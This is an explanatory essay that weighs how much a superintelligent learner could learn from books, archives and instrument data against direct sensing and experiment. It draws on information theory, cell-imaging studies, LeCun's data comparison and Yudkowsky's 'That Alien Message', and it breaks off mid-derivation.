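# How much a superintelligent learner could know from books and recorded data, and what new senses and instruments would add

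## Direct sensing, second-hand records and added senses: what is being compared

A superintelligent learner is a hypothetical system that draws conclusions from evidence far better and faster than any human or group of humans. It could read every book and paper and study every stored measurement. People disagree widely about how much it could learn that way and what it would still have to observe for itself. In the story *That Alien Message*, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky claims that a superintelligence with a webcam would be considering general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity, by the third frame of a falling apple. In *Thinkism*, published on The Technium, the technology writer Kevin Kelly argues that no intelligence could work out how the human body functions by reading the whole scientific literature and thinking about it, because the missing knowledge has to come from experiments,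 which take time.

### One cell, three sources

Suppose the learner wants to know whether genetically identical human cells all carry the same amounts of the enzymes that run their chemistry. It would find scattered reports in published papers that they do not. Individual studies had tied such differences to drug resistance and to the activation of immune cells, but nobody had surveyed the enzymes as a whole.

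Gnann, Sigaeva and colleagues (2026) made that survey in *Dissecting autonomous enzymatic variability in single cells*, and did the largest part of it using only existing images. These came from the Human Protein Atlas, a public collection that their own group had helped to build. It holds 17,180 microscope images covering 2,126 human enzymes, with a fluorescent antibody marking the enzyme in each. The amount or position of 805 of the enzymes (37.9 percent) differed from cell to cell within a single image, compared with 22.5 percent of all 13,147 proteins in the collection.

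Gnann and colleagues ran something close to a test of whether a reader could have worked out from text which proteins vary. They trained a simple classifier to predict this from the standard labels that biologists attach to each gene's function. It did badly, scoring 0.353 on a scale where 1 is perfect, and they called the result inconclusive. A program that counts labels is also a very poor stand-in for a superintelligent reader of the papers behind those labels, so the result shows at most that the answer was not obvious from the labels.

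Each stored image shows dead, stained cells at one moment. If two neighbouring cells differ, the image alone can't show whether the difference is lasting or whether they are similar cells at different points in their lives. An earlier dataset answered part of this question, because it recorded how far each cell had got in its cycle of growth and division. For 188 of 245 enzymes, the differences did not follow that cycle. To investigate the rest of the question, Gnann and colleagues used living cells. They grew whole populations from single cells carrying glowing versions of selected enzymes, and the variety came back within a few divisions, which is strong evidence against genetic differences as its source. Hourly pictures over 40 hours then showed HMGCS1, an enzyme of cholesterol synthesis, moving into the nucleus while its total amount held steady.

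A learner that controlled its own microscope could also choose when to look, which matters because imaging can damage cells. Stepp, Tortarolo and colleagues (2026), in *Smart hybrid microscopy for cell-friendly detection of rare events*, found that five minutes of fluorescence imaging at one frame per second broke the nuclear envelope, a sign of cell death, in half of their cells. An hour of phase-contrast imaging, which needs no dye, did no measurable harm. The team therefore built a microscope that films in phase contrast while a neural network scans the frames and switches on the fluorescence only when two of the cell's internal bodies touch. These contacts occurred about every 3.1 minutes and lasted about 20 seconds, so the cells received about 20 fluorescent exposures per contact instead of the 186 they would have received from continuous filming.

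The team used this gentler method to look for a difference in electrical potential that earlier work had reported in mitochondria that touch fat droplets, and did not find it. Light damage in the earlier work is one possible explanation, though the new experiment does not establish it. A learner that had only the earlier papers could have suspected the problem but could not have looked for the effect again.

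### Where sensing ends and the record begins

Direct sensing means observation through sensors the learner itself is connected to, while the thing observed is present. A second-hand record is anything the learner gets from a past observation by someone or something else, such as a textbook or a stored measurement. Instrument data, the stored readings of devices such as telescopes, sequencers and satellites, are second-hand for a learner that reads them later, even if they are accurate. Sense augmentation means connecting a learner to a kind of sensor it did not have, such as the microscope, so that it can use the readings as they arrive. Giving the Atlas images to a learner that had only handled text would add a new modality, meaning a new kind of input, but the images would still be second-hand records.

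These categories describe a learner's relation to a reading, so the same reading can fall under two of them for different learners. A measurement from the Hubble Space Telescope is first-hand for any system connected to the telescope when the light reaches its detector, and second-hand for anyone who opens the file the next morning. The numbers may be identical, but the later reader has lost the chance to act on them, for instance by pointing the telescope again while a supernova is still fading.

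Astronomers have a working rule for separating direct observation from second-hand use of data. *MAST's Impact* (2026), from STScI, the institute that keeps Hubble's archive, counts a paper as archival when none of its authors belonged to the team that proposed the observation. Second-hand data can still support valuable research. By the time Hubble had been running for eight years, archival papers made up most of the Hubble papers published each year. Papers also still cite data from the IUE satellite at a nearly steady rate, although its operators shut it down in 1996.

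Luuk (2026), in *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence*, draws the line more formally by defining a system's accessible knowledge base as the propositions it can reach without making new measurements or widening its permissions. This includes the open literature but excludes laboratories and any archive for which the system lacks the password. Excluding locked archives suits Luuk's subject, the governance of AI agents, but the question here is what records contain, so the superintelligent learner is assumed to have the passwords. The term "propositions" also fits papers better than images, since the Atlas pictures contained the pattern of variation before anyone had put it into a sentence.

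A learner can sense something directly without experimenting on it. Rates, Passmore and colleagues (2026), in *Smart microscopy*, call a microscope smart if it combines real-time analysis, feedback control and automated actuation, so that what it detects in the sample changes how it records the next frame. The self-focusing microscopes of the 1980s do not meet this definition. Most of the designs in their review adjust only the observation. Some also use light to change how the cells behave, which is an intervention because it deliberately sets a variable instead of observing what value it takes.

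The AI systems of late 2026 get most of their knowledge from records, mainly stored text and images. Agents built on language models also search the literature, write and run code on stored datasets, and call specialist models (King, *The Past and Future of AI Scientists*, 2026; *AI for Biologists*, 2026). Some now operate laboratory equipment. In *The Agentic AI Kerr Lab* (2026), agents plan experiments on a magnetic microscope and run it by replaying a researcher's recorded mouse and keyboard input. In *Agentic self-driving microscopy benchmarks support qualification but do not necessarily generalize* (2026), they control an X-ray microscope.

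### Measuring what a source gives

Comparing such different sources requires a common unit, here the bit. A bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. If an enzyme is equally likely to be in any of eight compartments of a cell, we can locate it with three yes-or-no questions that each halve the possibilities, so learning its location provides three bits.

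When the possible answers are not equally likely, entropy gives the average information in learning which one is true:

H = −Σ p log₂ p

where p runs over the probabilities of the possible answers. An enzyme picked at random from the Atlas has a 0.379 chance of varying between cells, so the entropy of the question "does it vary?" is 0.957 bits, a little under the full bit of a fair coin. For all 2,126 enzymes, treated as independent, that comes to about 2,035 bits, or 254 bytes. Two text messages would hold it. The 17,180 images behind the answer take up enormously more storage, and nearly all of that is detail with no bearing on this question. The size of an archive is thus a bad guide to how much it can tell a learner about any particular thing.

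Mutual information is the better guide. It is the amount by which knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another:

I(X;Y) = H(X) − H(X|Y)

where H(X|Y) is the entropy of X that remains, on average, once Y is known. Gnann and colleagues found that 39.8 percent of the enzymes with several locations in the cell vary, against 35.8 percent of those with one. That difference may interest a biologist. But work out the mutual information from their figures and it is about 0.001 bits, out of the 0.957 that the question holds. A learner that knew where every enzyme sits would still be almost wholly ignorant of which ones vary.

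How evidence changes a learner's beliefs also depends on what the learner believed beforehand. A prior is the set of probabilities the learner gives to hypotheses before it sees the evidence. If it knows nothing else about an enzyme, 37.9 percent is a sensible prior that the enzyme varies. Bayesian updating revises that figure by multiplying the prior odds by the ratio of the evidence's probability if the hypothesis is true to its probability if the hypothesis is false.

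Gnann and colleagues compared enzymes in the Atlas with another group's stored list of proteins whose amounts change with position in the mouse liver. Of the 805 enzymes that vary in the Atlas, 137 (17.0 percent) are on the liver list, compared with 149 (11.3 percent) of the 1,321 that do not vary. A varying enzyme is therefore about 1.5 times as likely to be on the list. Learning that an enzyme is listed raises the odds that it varies in the Atlas from 805 to 1,321 to 137 to 149, which is a rise in probability from 37.9 to 47.9 percent. With the same evidence, a learner that started from 5 percent would have reached only about 7 percent, and one that started from zero would have stayed at zero.

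*That Alien Message* points out that one more bit cannot be expected to eliminate more than half of the remaining probability. Suppose hypotheses with a total probability p predict "yes" and all the others predict "no". With probability p the answer is yes, which eliminates 1 − p of the probability; with probability 1 − p the answer is no, which eliminates p. The expected loss is 2p(1 − p), which is largest, at one half, when the hypotheses split evenly. If p is 0.9, it is 0.18. Twenty evenly splitting answers are enough to single out one hypothesis among a million, while twenty answers that the learner could have predicted eliminate almost nothing. A learner can therefore learn faster by choosing what to observe next, but a reader of archives can choose only among observations that somebody has already made.

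### Three meanings of "exceed"

Whether records exceed direct sensing depends on whether we compare how much of the world each covers, how much information each gives per hour, or which facts only one of them can reveal. For the cell, stored images cover more than direct sensing does and, for a while, give more information per hour. But direct sensing can answer at least one question biologists care about that stored images never could.

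Recorded data and direct sensing are easy to compare on coverage. Chandrasekaran, Seal and colleagues (2026), in *JUMP Cell Painting chemical dataset*, released 1.53 billion single-cell profiles from twelve laboratories, showing how human cells look after treatment with 115,796 compounds. To measure several enzymes in the same cells, Gnann and colleagues imaged 46,274 cells, roughly one for every 33,000 in the JUMP dataset. A learner with one microscope would not match the JUMP dataset's size. However, its profiles all come from human bone-cancer cells, so even a very large dataset can be narrow.

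Rate is harder to pin down because it changes as the learner goes along. An archive can be read as fast as the learner can compute, whereas contacts inside the cell arrive every three minutes however clever the observer is. Better control of the instrument helps up to a point. Rates and colleagues describe an early case in which a microscope that followed single cells automatically gave its users 20 times as much data as before. But an archive also runs out of new information. A second copy has the same entropy as the first but gives zero bits to a learner that drew every possible conclusion from the first, and from then on even a slow microscope supplies new information faster. The written record of recent events is also late. *The Impact of the MAST Data Archive* (2025) reports that half of Hubble's observing programmes had a first publication within 1.5 years, and 80 percent within 3.8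 years.

More intelligence helps least with reach. The Atlas shows one enzyme at a time, each in different cells. Suppose enzymes A and B are each abundant in half of all cells. The share of cells rich in both could be anything from zero to 50 percent, and separate images of A and B would look the same in every case. A learner that understood how cells regulate the two enzymes might still make a good guess, so the limit is on what these images can add to whatever else the learner knows. Gnann and colleagues resolved this for a small set of enzymes by staining the same cells repeatedly, and found a continuum of chemical states rather than a few distinct types.

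Some information is available only from records. The International Ultraviolet Explorer satellite measured ultraviolet light from stars until 1996, and no telescope built now can measure that light again. If an event left no record or other trace, a learner cannot find out about it from either records or new sensors.

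## How much of the world has been recorded, and what is lost on the way into the record

All the text on the web pages that Google indexes would fit on about a hundred large hard drives. In *Will we run out of data?*, Villalobos, Ho and colleagues (2022) assumed that the index holds about 250 billion pages, each with about 7,000 bytes of plain text. Their 2024 revision puts the total at 510 trillion tokens, the word fragments that language models process, with a 95 percent interval from 130 trillion to 2,100 trillion. At four bytes per token, that is about 2 petabytes, or 2 million gigabytes. They estimated 3,100 trillion tokens for the whole web, including pages that no search engine lists, from the number of internet users and how much each one writes.

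Much of this is worth little to a language model. The research institute Epoch AI estimates the usable stock at 300 trillion tokens in *Will we run out of data?*, a summary of its paper. That figure excludes poor text and allows for several passes over the rest. A superintelligent learner would have different standards, since a badly written forum post may be the only account of how a machine failed. Published science is a small part of the total. The blog Educating Silicon estimates that all academic articles come to about 1 trillion tokens, or 4 terabytes, small enough to fit on one drive.

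Scientific instruments have produced far more bytes than writers have. *CERN CTA Service* (Leduc, 2026) reported that CERN, the particle physics laboratory near Geneva, had more than 1.4 exabytes (1,400 petabytes) of physics data on tape in June 2026. That is about 700 times the text of the indexed web, and more than three times the 420 petabytes the tapes held less than four years earlier. When the data from CERN's Large Hadron Collider passed one exabyte in 2025, *Hidden treasures* (Diaconu and Schwickerath, 2025) called it the largest scientific data set anyone had accumulated.

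NASA counted 178.7 petabytes in its Earth observation archive at the end of September 2025, and a NASA presentation (2026) gives 148.8 petabytes without duplicates. The archive was growing by 160 terabytes a day, so every 13 days it added as many bytes as the text of the indexed web contains. The radar satellite NISAR generates about 40 petabytes a year, according to the University of Alaska Fairbanks' *UAF satellite facility to manage massive NASA data surge*. In astronomy, the Gaia space telescope spent almost 11 years measuring the positions, distances and motions of about two billion celestial objects, as DLR's *Gaia space telescope produces largest star catalogue to date* (2026) reports.

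China's Genome Sequence Archive held 83 petabytes by August 2025, according to *Database resources of the National Genomics Data Center*. Such archives mostly store raw reads, which are short, overlapping stretches of DNA sequence that a machine has read, covering the same letters many times. *The European Nucleotide Archive in 2025* (Yuan, Ahamed and colleagues, 2025) lists over 37 million sets of raw reads in the European archive, whose assembled and annotated sequences total 26 trillion letters. Each letter is one of four, so it carries at most two bits, and all 26 trillion would fit into 6.5 terabytes.

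### How much gets through a person

Human senses take in information about as fast as a very good internet connection delivers it, but hardly any of it affects what a person does. In *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, Zheng and Meister (2024) estimated both how fast the senses take in information and how much of it affects behaviour. A single cone, one of the eye's receptors for daylight and colour, can transmit about 270 bits per second, so the six million cones in one eye can transmit about 1.6 billion. At 50 electrical spikes per second in each fibre and about two bits per spike, the optic nerve's million fibres can carry at most 100 million bits per second.

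To estimate the rate of human output, Zheng and Meister considered a typist who copies two words a second, at five letters per word. English is so predictable that each letter adds only about one bit, so the typist produces about 10 bits per second. Other tasks give similar figures. A Rubik's cube has about 2⁶⁵ arrangements, and competitors who solve it blindfolded first inspect it for about 5.5 seconds, so they take in about 11.8 bits per second. Champions at memorising binary digits manage 4.9 bits per second. The highest rates in the survey, for recognising objects, are 30 to 50 bits per second.

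This measure deliberately leaves out a great deal. Jiang (2026) explains in *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* that it counts only differences that change the outcome of the task, so pressing the same key a little harder adds nothing. Jiang also notes that the measurements all come from people using their ordinary bodies. There might be a faster stream of plans or ideas inside the brain, but its size is unknown.

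The writer's rate of output, though, limits every written record. Someone who watches a battle for an hour and then writes about it for an hour gets roughly 36,000 bits, or 4.5 kilobytes, onto the page. During the hour of watching, the cones of one eye could have transmitted about 160 million times as much. Nearly all the difference is flicker and repetition that no historian would want, but the writer had to decide what to keep before knowing what later readers would ask. Recording with a camera requires fewer such decisions, which is one reason instrument archives are so much larger than libraries.

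Reading has the same limit. Zheng and Meister calculate that a person who took in 10 bits every second for 100 years, without sleep, would acquire less than 4 gigabytes. If academic prose also carries about one bit per letter, absorbing the papers on that one hard drive would take some 130 such lifetimes. So a learner that had read and remembered all of them would have a body of information that no human has ever had, even if it reasoned no better than a person.

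### LeCun's four-year-old

Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks who spent 12 years as Meta's chief AI scientist, argued in a 2024 interview (Lex Fridman Podcast, *Transcript for Yann Lecun*) that all this text is less data than it seems. He estimated that a large language model is trained on about 10 trillion tokens of two bytes each, or 20 trillion bytes, which would take a person 170,000 years to read. But a four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours, and if the optic nerve carries 20 megabytes per second, the child has received about 1,000 trillion bytes through the eyes, or 50 times as much. LeCun concluded that most of our knowledge comes from observing and interacting with the world.

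LeCun later dropped the factor of 50. Economist Writing Every Day's *Meta AI Chief Yann LeCun Notes Limits of Large Language Models* quotes a version in which the optic nerve carries only one megabyte per second and the model's training text has grown to 100 trillion bytes, so the amounts of visual data and text are roughly equal. He used the equal figures in Paris in 2026, according to The Next Web's *A four-year-old has seen more of the world than ChatGPT*.

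Both sides of the comparison are very uncertain. *The restless brain* estimates that only a million bits per second leave the retina, about an eighth of LeCun's lower figure. With that estimate, and with the whole indexed web in place of one model's training data, the text exceeds the child's visual data by nearly 300 to 1. The result can be 50 to 1 in favor of the child or 300 to 1 in favor of the text, depending on which published numbers one picks, so the arithmetic is only weak support for the argument.

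Raw byte counts are also a flawed measure of information. Lex Fridman, the interviewer, objected that language is already highly compressed. A sentence such as "unsupported objects fall" summarizes an enormous number of observations, while a child looking at a wall for a minute receives many megabytes and learns almost nothing. *Highlights from Lex Fridman’s interview of Yann LeCun*, which checks the arithmetic of the original version, adds that the visual stream probably contains orders of magnitude less information than its byte count suggests.

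LeCun accepts that vision is redundant and says that this is an advantage. According to the data scientist Tho Le's notes on the argument, Le (2025), in *Model Distillation*, he replies that redundancy is exactly what self-supervised learning needs. In this kind of training, a system hides part of its data from itself and learns to predict it from the rest. If the parts had nothing in common, there would be nothing to learn. A ball's position in one frame is a strong clue to its position in the next, and the regularity that links them is the physics that the child picks up.

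This is a good reply to the claim that redundant data are useless, but it doesn't show that the byte count measures how much a child learns. LeCun's example of unpredictable detail is the texture of a carpet that comes into view as a camera turns. Such detail makes up much of the raw data, and the systems he now builds learn to ignore it. Nobody has measured how many bits of the remaining, predictable structure a child extracts in four years.

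Zheng and Meister suggest that the amount of information an animal learns from vision could be tiny. Their example is an experiment in which kittens grew up surrounded by vertical stripes, and the wiring of their visual cortex changed. If the kittens learned perfectly that edges lie within a range of 40 degrees instead of 180, they gained log₂(180/40), or about two bits. But this calculation covers only one statistic of what the kittens saw. It leaves out the particular places and faces that an animal also learns by looking, so it can't set a limit on everything an animal learns from vision.

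Children do learn language from far fewer words than models get. Frank (2023) estimated that a five-year-old has heard at most about 60 million words, while training sets contain a trillion tokens or more. Seeing and handling things may make up the difference, as LeCun would expect, but so might the brain's inherited structure or a better way of learning from each sentence. We can't tell which from the comparison alone. LeCun's argument about what text leaves out is stronger. People rarely write down what every reader already knows, such as how a cup feels when it starts to slip, so even a huge library may contain little of what a four-year-old finds obvious.

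### What a report can carry

Some losses on the way into the record follow from mathematics. Let X be a fact about the world, Y an observation of it, and Z a report whose writer had only Y to go on. The data processing inequality, which Zenil, Uthamacumaran and Ozelim (2026), in *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators*, apply to models that train on their own output, states that

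I(X;Z) ≤ I(X;Y)

In words, the report cannot give its readers more information about the world than the observation gave. To see why, write the information that Y and Z together provide about X in two ways:

I(X;Y,Z) = I(X;Y) + I(X;Z|Y) = I(X;Z) + I(X;Y|Z)

Anyone who has the observation Y learns nothing more about X from the report Z, so I(X;Z|Y) = 0 and I(X;Y) = I(X;Z) + I(X;Y|Z). Mutual information is never negative, so the report can't contain more information about X than the observation does. The loss is exactly I(X;Y|Z), which is how much someone who has read the report could still learn about X from the observation.

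Suppose a river floods a village in half of all years. A witness remembers each year correctly nine times out of ten, which gives 0.53 bits of information per year. A clerk who copies the witness's list also gets one entry in ten wrong. The copy is then right 82 percent of the time (the clerk's error occasionally reverses the witness's) and contains 0.32 bits per year. If only the copy survives, no reader, however intelligent, can recover the missing 0.21 bits from it.

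A summary can leave out almost everything and still keep all the information needed to answer a particular question. If someone tosses a coin 100 times and records only "63 heads", that count is as good as the full sequence for estimating the coin's bias, provided the tosses were independent. But it doesn't show whether the heads came in runs. How much a summary loses therefore depends on what people later want to learn from it, which the person writing it usually knows only in part.

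Processing can also make information easier to use, even though it can't create any. Zenil and colleagues make this point about learners with finite resources, who may differ in how much they can get out of the same data. Most people would rather have a table of star positions than the photographic plates it was measured from. A superintelligent learner would need that help less than we do, and would lose more whenever an archive kept the table and threw away the plates.

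### Why a library can still beat a pair of eyes

The inequality compares a report with the observation behind it. It is not an argument against libraries, because a library holds reports of observations that its reader never made. If the village had three witnesses, each with their own clerk, and all six people made their mistakes independently, each copied list would be right 82 percent of the time. A reader who went with the majority of the three lists would be right 91 percent of the time, slightly more often than any one of the witnesses.

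How far this can go depends on whether the errors are independent. Suppose n reports give the same quantity, each with an error of variance s², and the errors of any two reports have correlation r. The variance of the sum of the errors contains n terms of s² and, for the pairs, n(n − 1) terms of rs². Dividing by n² gives the variance of the mean:

s²(r + (1 − r)/n)

If r is zero, the variance is s²/n, and more reports always help. Otherwise, only the second term shrinks as n grows, so the variance cannot fall below the first. At r = 0.1, that limit is s²/10, the same variance that ten independent reports would give. The table shows how many independent reports would give the same variance as a given number of correlated ones.

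| Reports in the pile | r = 0.01 | r = 0.1 | r = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9.2 | 5.3 | 1.8 |
| 100 | 50.3 | 9.2 | 2.0 |
| 1,000 | 91.0 | 9.9 | 2.0 |
| No limit | 100 | 10 | 2 |

A correlation of 0.1 between the errors in any two reports would be hard to notice, but it makes the last 900 of a thousand reports nearly useless. More intelligence doesn't help with the averaging, because when all the reports are equally good and equally correlated, no other weighting beats the plain mean. It could help the learner find out why the errors agree. If all the thermometers came from one factory whose records show that they read half a degree high, the learner can subtract the half degree. Without such a clue, it needs a source with different faults. One reading of the same quality from an unrelated instrument adds a full independent report, while another thousand of the old kind would add about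 0.04 of one.

The discussion so far concerns many reports of one thing, but most records in a library concern different things. Gaia, for example, surveyed two billion different objects. A learner that built its own Gaia would need another 11 years to repeat the survey, and it could not observe the earlier sky. The advantage of old records over direct sensing comes mostly from their coverage of many places and times.

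### What is missing from the record

Some things are missing from the record because nobody measured them. Biologists have used the fly's visual system for decades to test methods of measuring information in nerve cells, yet when Zheng and Meister asked researchers in the field, they found no attempt to measure how much information the whole fly acts on. Using another group's published recordings of how a tethered fly twists when its surroundings rotate, Zheng and Meister calculated a rate of 0.62 bits per second. That covers only one dimension of flight control, and measuring the rest would require new experiments. A missing variable can also mislead a reader about what causes what, which is one reason to do experiments.

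CERN's collider produces far more data than anyone could store, so a filter called the trigger discards all but a tiny fraction before storage (Harris, *CERN hits one exabyte of stored experimental data from the LHC*). Physicists choose the trigger's rules according to what they think might be interesting. If an unexpected kind of event fails those rules, the largest scientific data set in existence has no trace of it, and a learner could find it only by changing the trigger and running the collider again.

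Other results exist but never reach the journals. *Selective Publication of Antidepressant Trials and Its Influence on Apparent Efficacy* (Turner, Matthews and colleagues, 2008) compared the published literature with the files of the US Food and Drug Administration, to which companies had to report their trials. The agency judged 38 of 74 trials to be positive, and 37 of these were published. Of the other 36, 22 were not published, 11 were published in a way that made them look positive, and three were published as not positive. In the journals, 48 of 51 trials, or 94 percent, therefore appeared positive, while the agency had judged 51 percent of all 74 to be positive.

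A learner that knew these habits could correct for them to some extent. Of the 48 papers that looked positive, 37 were, so it should give each one a 77 percent chance of being positive, but it still couldn't tell which 11 were wrong. Reading more papers produced in the same way wouldn't help, because they would all share the bias. Turner and colleagues solved the problem by checking the papers against the agency's files, and a superintelligent learner with access to those files could do the same. In the many fields where no regulator keeps such files, the missing results may be in private notebooks or not recorded at all.

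Skill is also hard to record, because the people who have it often can't say what they know. In *The TEA Set* (1974), the sociologist Harry Collins studied British laboratories trying to copy a new type of gas laser, and he found none that had succeeded using only written sources. Those that succeeded had been in contact with people who already had a working laser. This is good evidence about human readers but weaker evidence about a superintelligent one. Some of what the papers lacked may have been ordinary facts about electronics that nobody had thought to mention, and a learner who understood physics thoroughly might have worked them out.

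Physical skills seem harder to learn from text. Jiang argues that a pianist's ability cannot simply pass from one brain to another, because the pattern of brain activity would have to suit the second person's hands, muscles and senses. Riding a bicycle similarly depends on feeling and correcting errors with a particular body on a particular bicycle. If Jiang is right, a learner with a robot body would still need some practice, even if it had a complete recording of one cyclist's nerves and muscles. It is unclear how much of that practice would have to be physical, since a learner that could simulate its own body accurately might do most of it in simulation.

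Rounding is usually harmless, but it matters in systems where small differences grow instead of dying away. In 1961 the meteorologist Edward Lorenz wanted to repeat part of a simulated weather forecast and typed in the starting values from a printout. The computer had been working with 0.506127, but the printout had only 0.506, to save space. Within about two months of simulated time, the new weather bore no resemblance to the old, although the lost three digits held only about ten bits of information. In such a system, a reader of rounded records can't reconstruct the distant past or predict the distant future, even with a perfect theory.

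Errors also spread when writers copy from each other. Simkin and Roychowdhury (2003), in *Read Before You Cite!*, found misprints in 196 of about 4,300 citations of one well-known physics paper. There were only 45 different misprints, and one of them appeared 78 times. That many people are very unlikely to have made the same slip independently, and Simkin and Roychowdhury estimated that only about a fifth of those who cite a paper have read it. Such copying raises r in the pooling formula. The repeated misprints are also evidence of who copied from whom, so a careful reader of the whole literature could use them to work out how many sources are independent.

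That is likely to become harder as language models write more of the web. Axios' *AI hasn't overtaken human writers online* (2026) reports that the company Graphite analyzed 55,400 English-language pages and found that mainly AI-generated articles have made up about half of new articles since early 2025. Pew Research Center cites another 2026 study, by Dolezal and colleagues, that put the figure at 35 percent of newly published material. By the data processing inequality, an article that a model produced purely from older text contains no information about the world beyond what was in that text and the prompt. Many AI-generated articles do include something new, because a person put a fresh fact into the prompt or the model looked something up. But a model can restate an error in a thousand different wordings, with no shared misprint to reveal the copying. The page where the error started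 may also be gone, since Villalobos and colleagues collected estimates that between 2 and 16 percent of web links stop working each year.

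## How much can be inferred from a few observations

A record that leaves out most of what its author saw could still be enough for a reader who learns far more from each bit than people do. *That Alien Message* (Yudkowsky, 2008) argues that people learn very little from each bit they receive.

The story takes place on an Earth where the average IQ is 140 by our standards and one person in a thousand is a potential Einstein. One night the stars begin to change, one per second, each becoming exactly 256 times brighter or dimmer. Astronomers record each change as a bit. The changes stop after 4,194,304 bits, about a month and a half later.

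Nobody has told the physicists what the bits mean. They notice that the bits fall into groups of 32 that resemble their neighbours, and that the pattern roughly repeats every 512 groups, or 16,384 bits. So they have a grid 512 cells wide and 256 high, with 32 bits in each cell. Cells resemble their neighbours along a row more closely than those above and below, which counts against the obvious guess that the grid is a flat picture, because a picture on a symmetrical grid should show no such difference. Years later, two theories remain. Either the grid is a view of objects in a space of five dimensions, three of one kind and two of another, or it is a cellular automaton, a pattern of cells that change by a fixed rule. The physicists distrust complicated models fitted to the whole grid, so they show new students only the first 32 rows and check how well the students' theories predict the other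 224.

A second grid arrives after ten years. It fits small movements of objects in the five-dimensional space and looks nothing like the next step of any leading automaton. The third grid arrives ten years later. Detecting a change in speed takes three positions, so the physicists can now measure accelerations, and they have to revise their equations heavily. The fourth grid adds little, and the fifth looks almost exactly as they expected.

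Yudkowsky concludes that even Einstein came nowhere near using his senses efficiently. He claims that a superintelligence watching a falling apple through a webcam would be considering general relativity by the third frame, though it might rank the theory below Newton's mechanics. It might even guess the theory from one frame of a bent blade of grass. His reasons are that the laws of physics are not very complicated, and that the mathematician Bernhard Riemann had worked out curved geometry before Einstein had any use for it.

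The story isn't evidence that the physicists would succeed, because Yudkowsky decides what they find. He also gives them a message that is easier to decode than it could have been. They discover the grid because neighbouring cells look alike, and a well-compressed video file would have almost none of that similarity. But he uses the story mainly to argue about how far a learner could surpass humans, and for that he relies on an ideal that mathematicians can define exactly.

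### Solomonoff's ideal reasoner

Ray Solomonoff proposed this ideal, now known as Solomonoff induction, in the 1960s. The reasoner considers every computer program that could have produced the data so far, gives each a weight that halves with every extra bit of length, and predicts by weighted vote. In the notation of Wan and Mei (2025), in *Large Language Models as Computable Approximations to Solomonoff Induction*, the weight of a string of bits x is

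M(x) = Σ 2^(−ℓ(p)), summed over all programs p whose output begins with x

where ℓ(p) is the length of p in bits on some fixed universal computer, meaning one that can run any program. The probability that the next bit is 1 is then M(x1)/M(x), where x1 is x with a 1 added at the end.

Suppose only two programs fit the data, a 10-bit program that prints a 1 next and a 13-bit program that prints a 0. The shorter program has 8 times the weight of the longer one, so the reasoner gives the 1 a probability of 8/9. If the next bit is a 0, it rules out the shorter program.

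If a K-bit program is generating the data, it is one of the programs this method combines, with weight 2^(−K), so M(x) is at least 2^(−K) times the probability that the true program gives to x. Taking logarithms shows that the reasoner's total surprise is at most K bits greater than that of someone who knew the true program from the start, however long the data go on. *Toward a Theoretical Understanding of Transformer Attention* (2026) points out that the average excess per observation shrinks towards zero.

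Nobody can build this reasoner, however many computers they have. Calculating M(x) exactly requires knowing which programs will ever print x. Some programs run for a long time without printing anything, and no general method can determine whether such a program will eventually print something or run forever. This is Alan Turing's halting problem. One can run more and more programs for longer and longer and add up the weights of those that have printed x. The total climbs towards M(x), but one never learns how much is still missing.

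Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland (2026), in *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction*, describe a problem that affects approximations too. For any predictor that a computer can run, a slightly longer program can run that predictor and always print the bit it rated less likely. The predictor never does better than a coin toss on this sequence, while Solomonoff's ideal would learn to predict it, because a finite program produced it. So for every real learner, however intelligent, there are sequences it will never learn to predict. We have no reason to expect nature to produce sequences that are built to defeat a particular learner, so this is a weak argument against expecting a lot from a superintelligence. But it does mean that nobody can simply assume the ideal's guarantees hold for a machine.

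Yudkowsky concedes that each bit can eliminate, in expectation, at most half the remaining probability, but this limit is extremely high for a whole grid. If each of the grid's 4,194,304 bits split the hypotheses evenly, together they could single out one hypothesis among 2 to the power 4,194,304, a number with more than 1.2 million digits. He complains that people hear that a limit exists and assume it must be near human performance, and he is right that this doesn't follow.

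He also makes two concessions more briefly, and these weaken his argument the most. He concedes that a redundant message conveys no more information than its compressed version, and that a bit is no evidence about a quantity if the two are uncorrelated across the worlds the learner thinks probable.

### What three frames leave open

A computational physicist who writes as titotal replied in *Could a superintelligence deduce general relativity from a falling apple?* (2023). The post takes the claim to mean that three frames would give Newtonian gravity a high probability, and that one frame of an apple and one of grass would give general relativity a decent probability. This reading is stronger than what Yudkowsky wrote. A monkey at a typewriter could also produce the equations, so titotal argues that the learner should be judged by whether it could use the frames to achieve anything.

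Even according to the reply, a learner could learn an enormous amount from the first few frames. It could work out from two views of a slightly turned apple that objects exist and have three dimensions. A third frame could suggest acceleration. After that the returns fall quickly, because the frames repeat each other. Suppose each frame gives an equally good, independent reading of the apple's acceleration. The uncertainty then shrinks in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of frames, so doubling the frames adds half a bit of information about the acceleration. Going from 20 frames to 2,000 adds ½ log₂ 100, or about 3.3 bits. If each frame is the size of one of the story's grids, the extra 1,980 frames take up 8.3 billion bits of storage.

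By then the learner has found a steady downward acceleration, which many theories predict. The camera might be on an accelerating spaceship. The ground might pull everything down at the same rate, or objects might speed up whenever nothing stops them. To explain the fall by an attraction between masses, the learner has to suppose that an object outside the frame is nearly 10²⁶ times as massive as the apple. Two apples falling side by side even look like evidence against such an attraction, since they fall in parallel rather than towards each other.

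They do attract each other, of course. Several of the figures in titotal's post are off, so it is worth working them out again. For two apples of 0.1 kg half a metre apart, Newton's law gives

F = Gm₁m₂/r² = 6.67 × 10⁻¹¹ × 0.1 × 0.1 / 0.5² ≈ 2.7 × 10⁻¹² newtons

Dividing by the mass of one apple gives an acceleration of 2.7 × 10⁻¹¹ metres per second per second. In ten seconds each apple moves ½at², or about 1.3 nanometres. The post gives a tenth of a nanometre because it uses the number for the force as the acceleration, without dividing by mass. Alone in empty space, the apples would meet after about 30 hours, not the five days the post gives. A webcam still could not detect the movement, because 1.3 nanometres is only about a millionth of a millimetre.

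### How many observations it takes

A sensor can sometimes detect an effect much smaller than its own noise, if it takes enough readings. Suppose theory A predicts a reading of m, theory B predicts m + d, and each reading y has independent, bell-shaped noise with standard deviation s. The natural logarithm of the evidence for A over B from one reading is

[(y − m − d)² − (y − m)²] / 2s²

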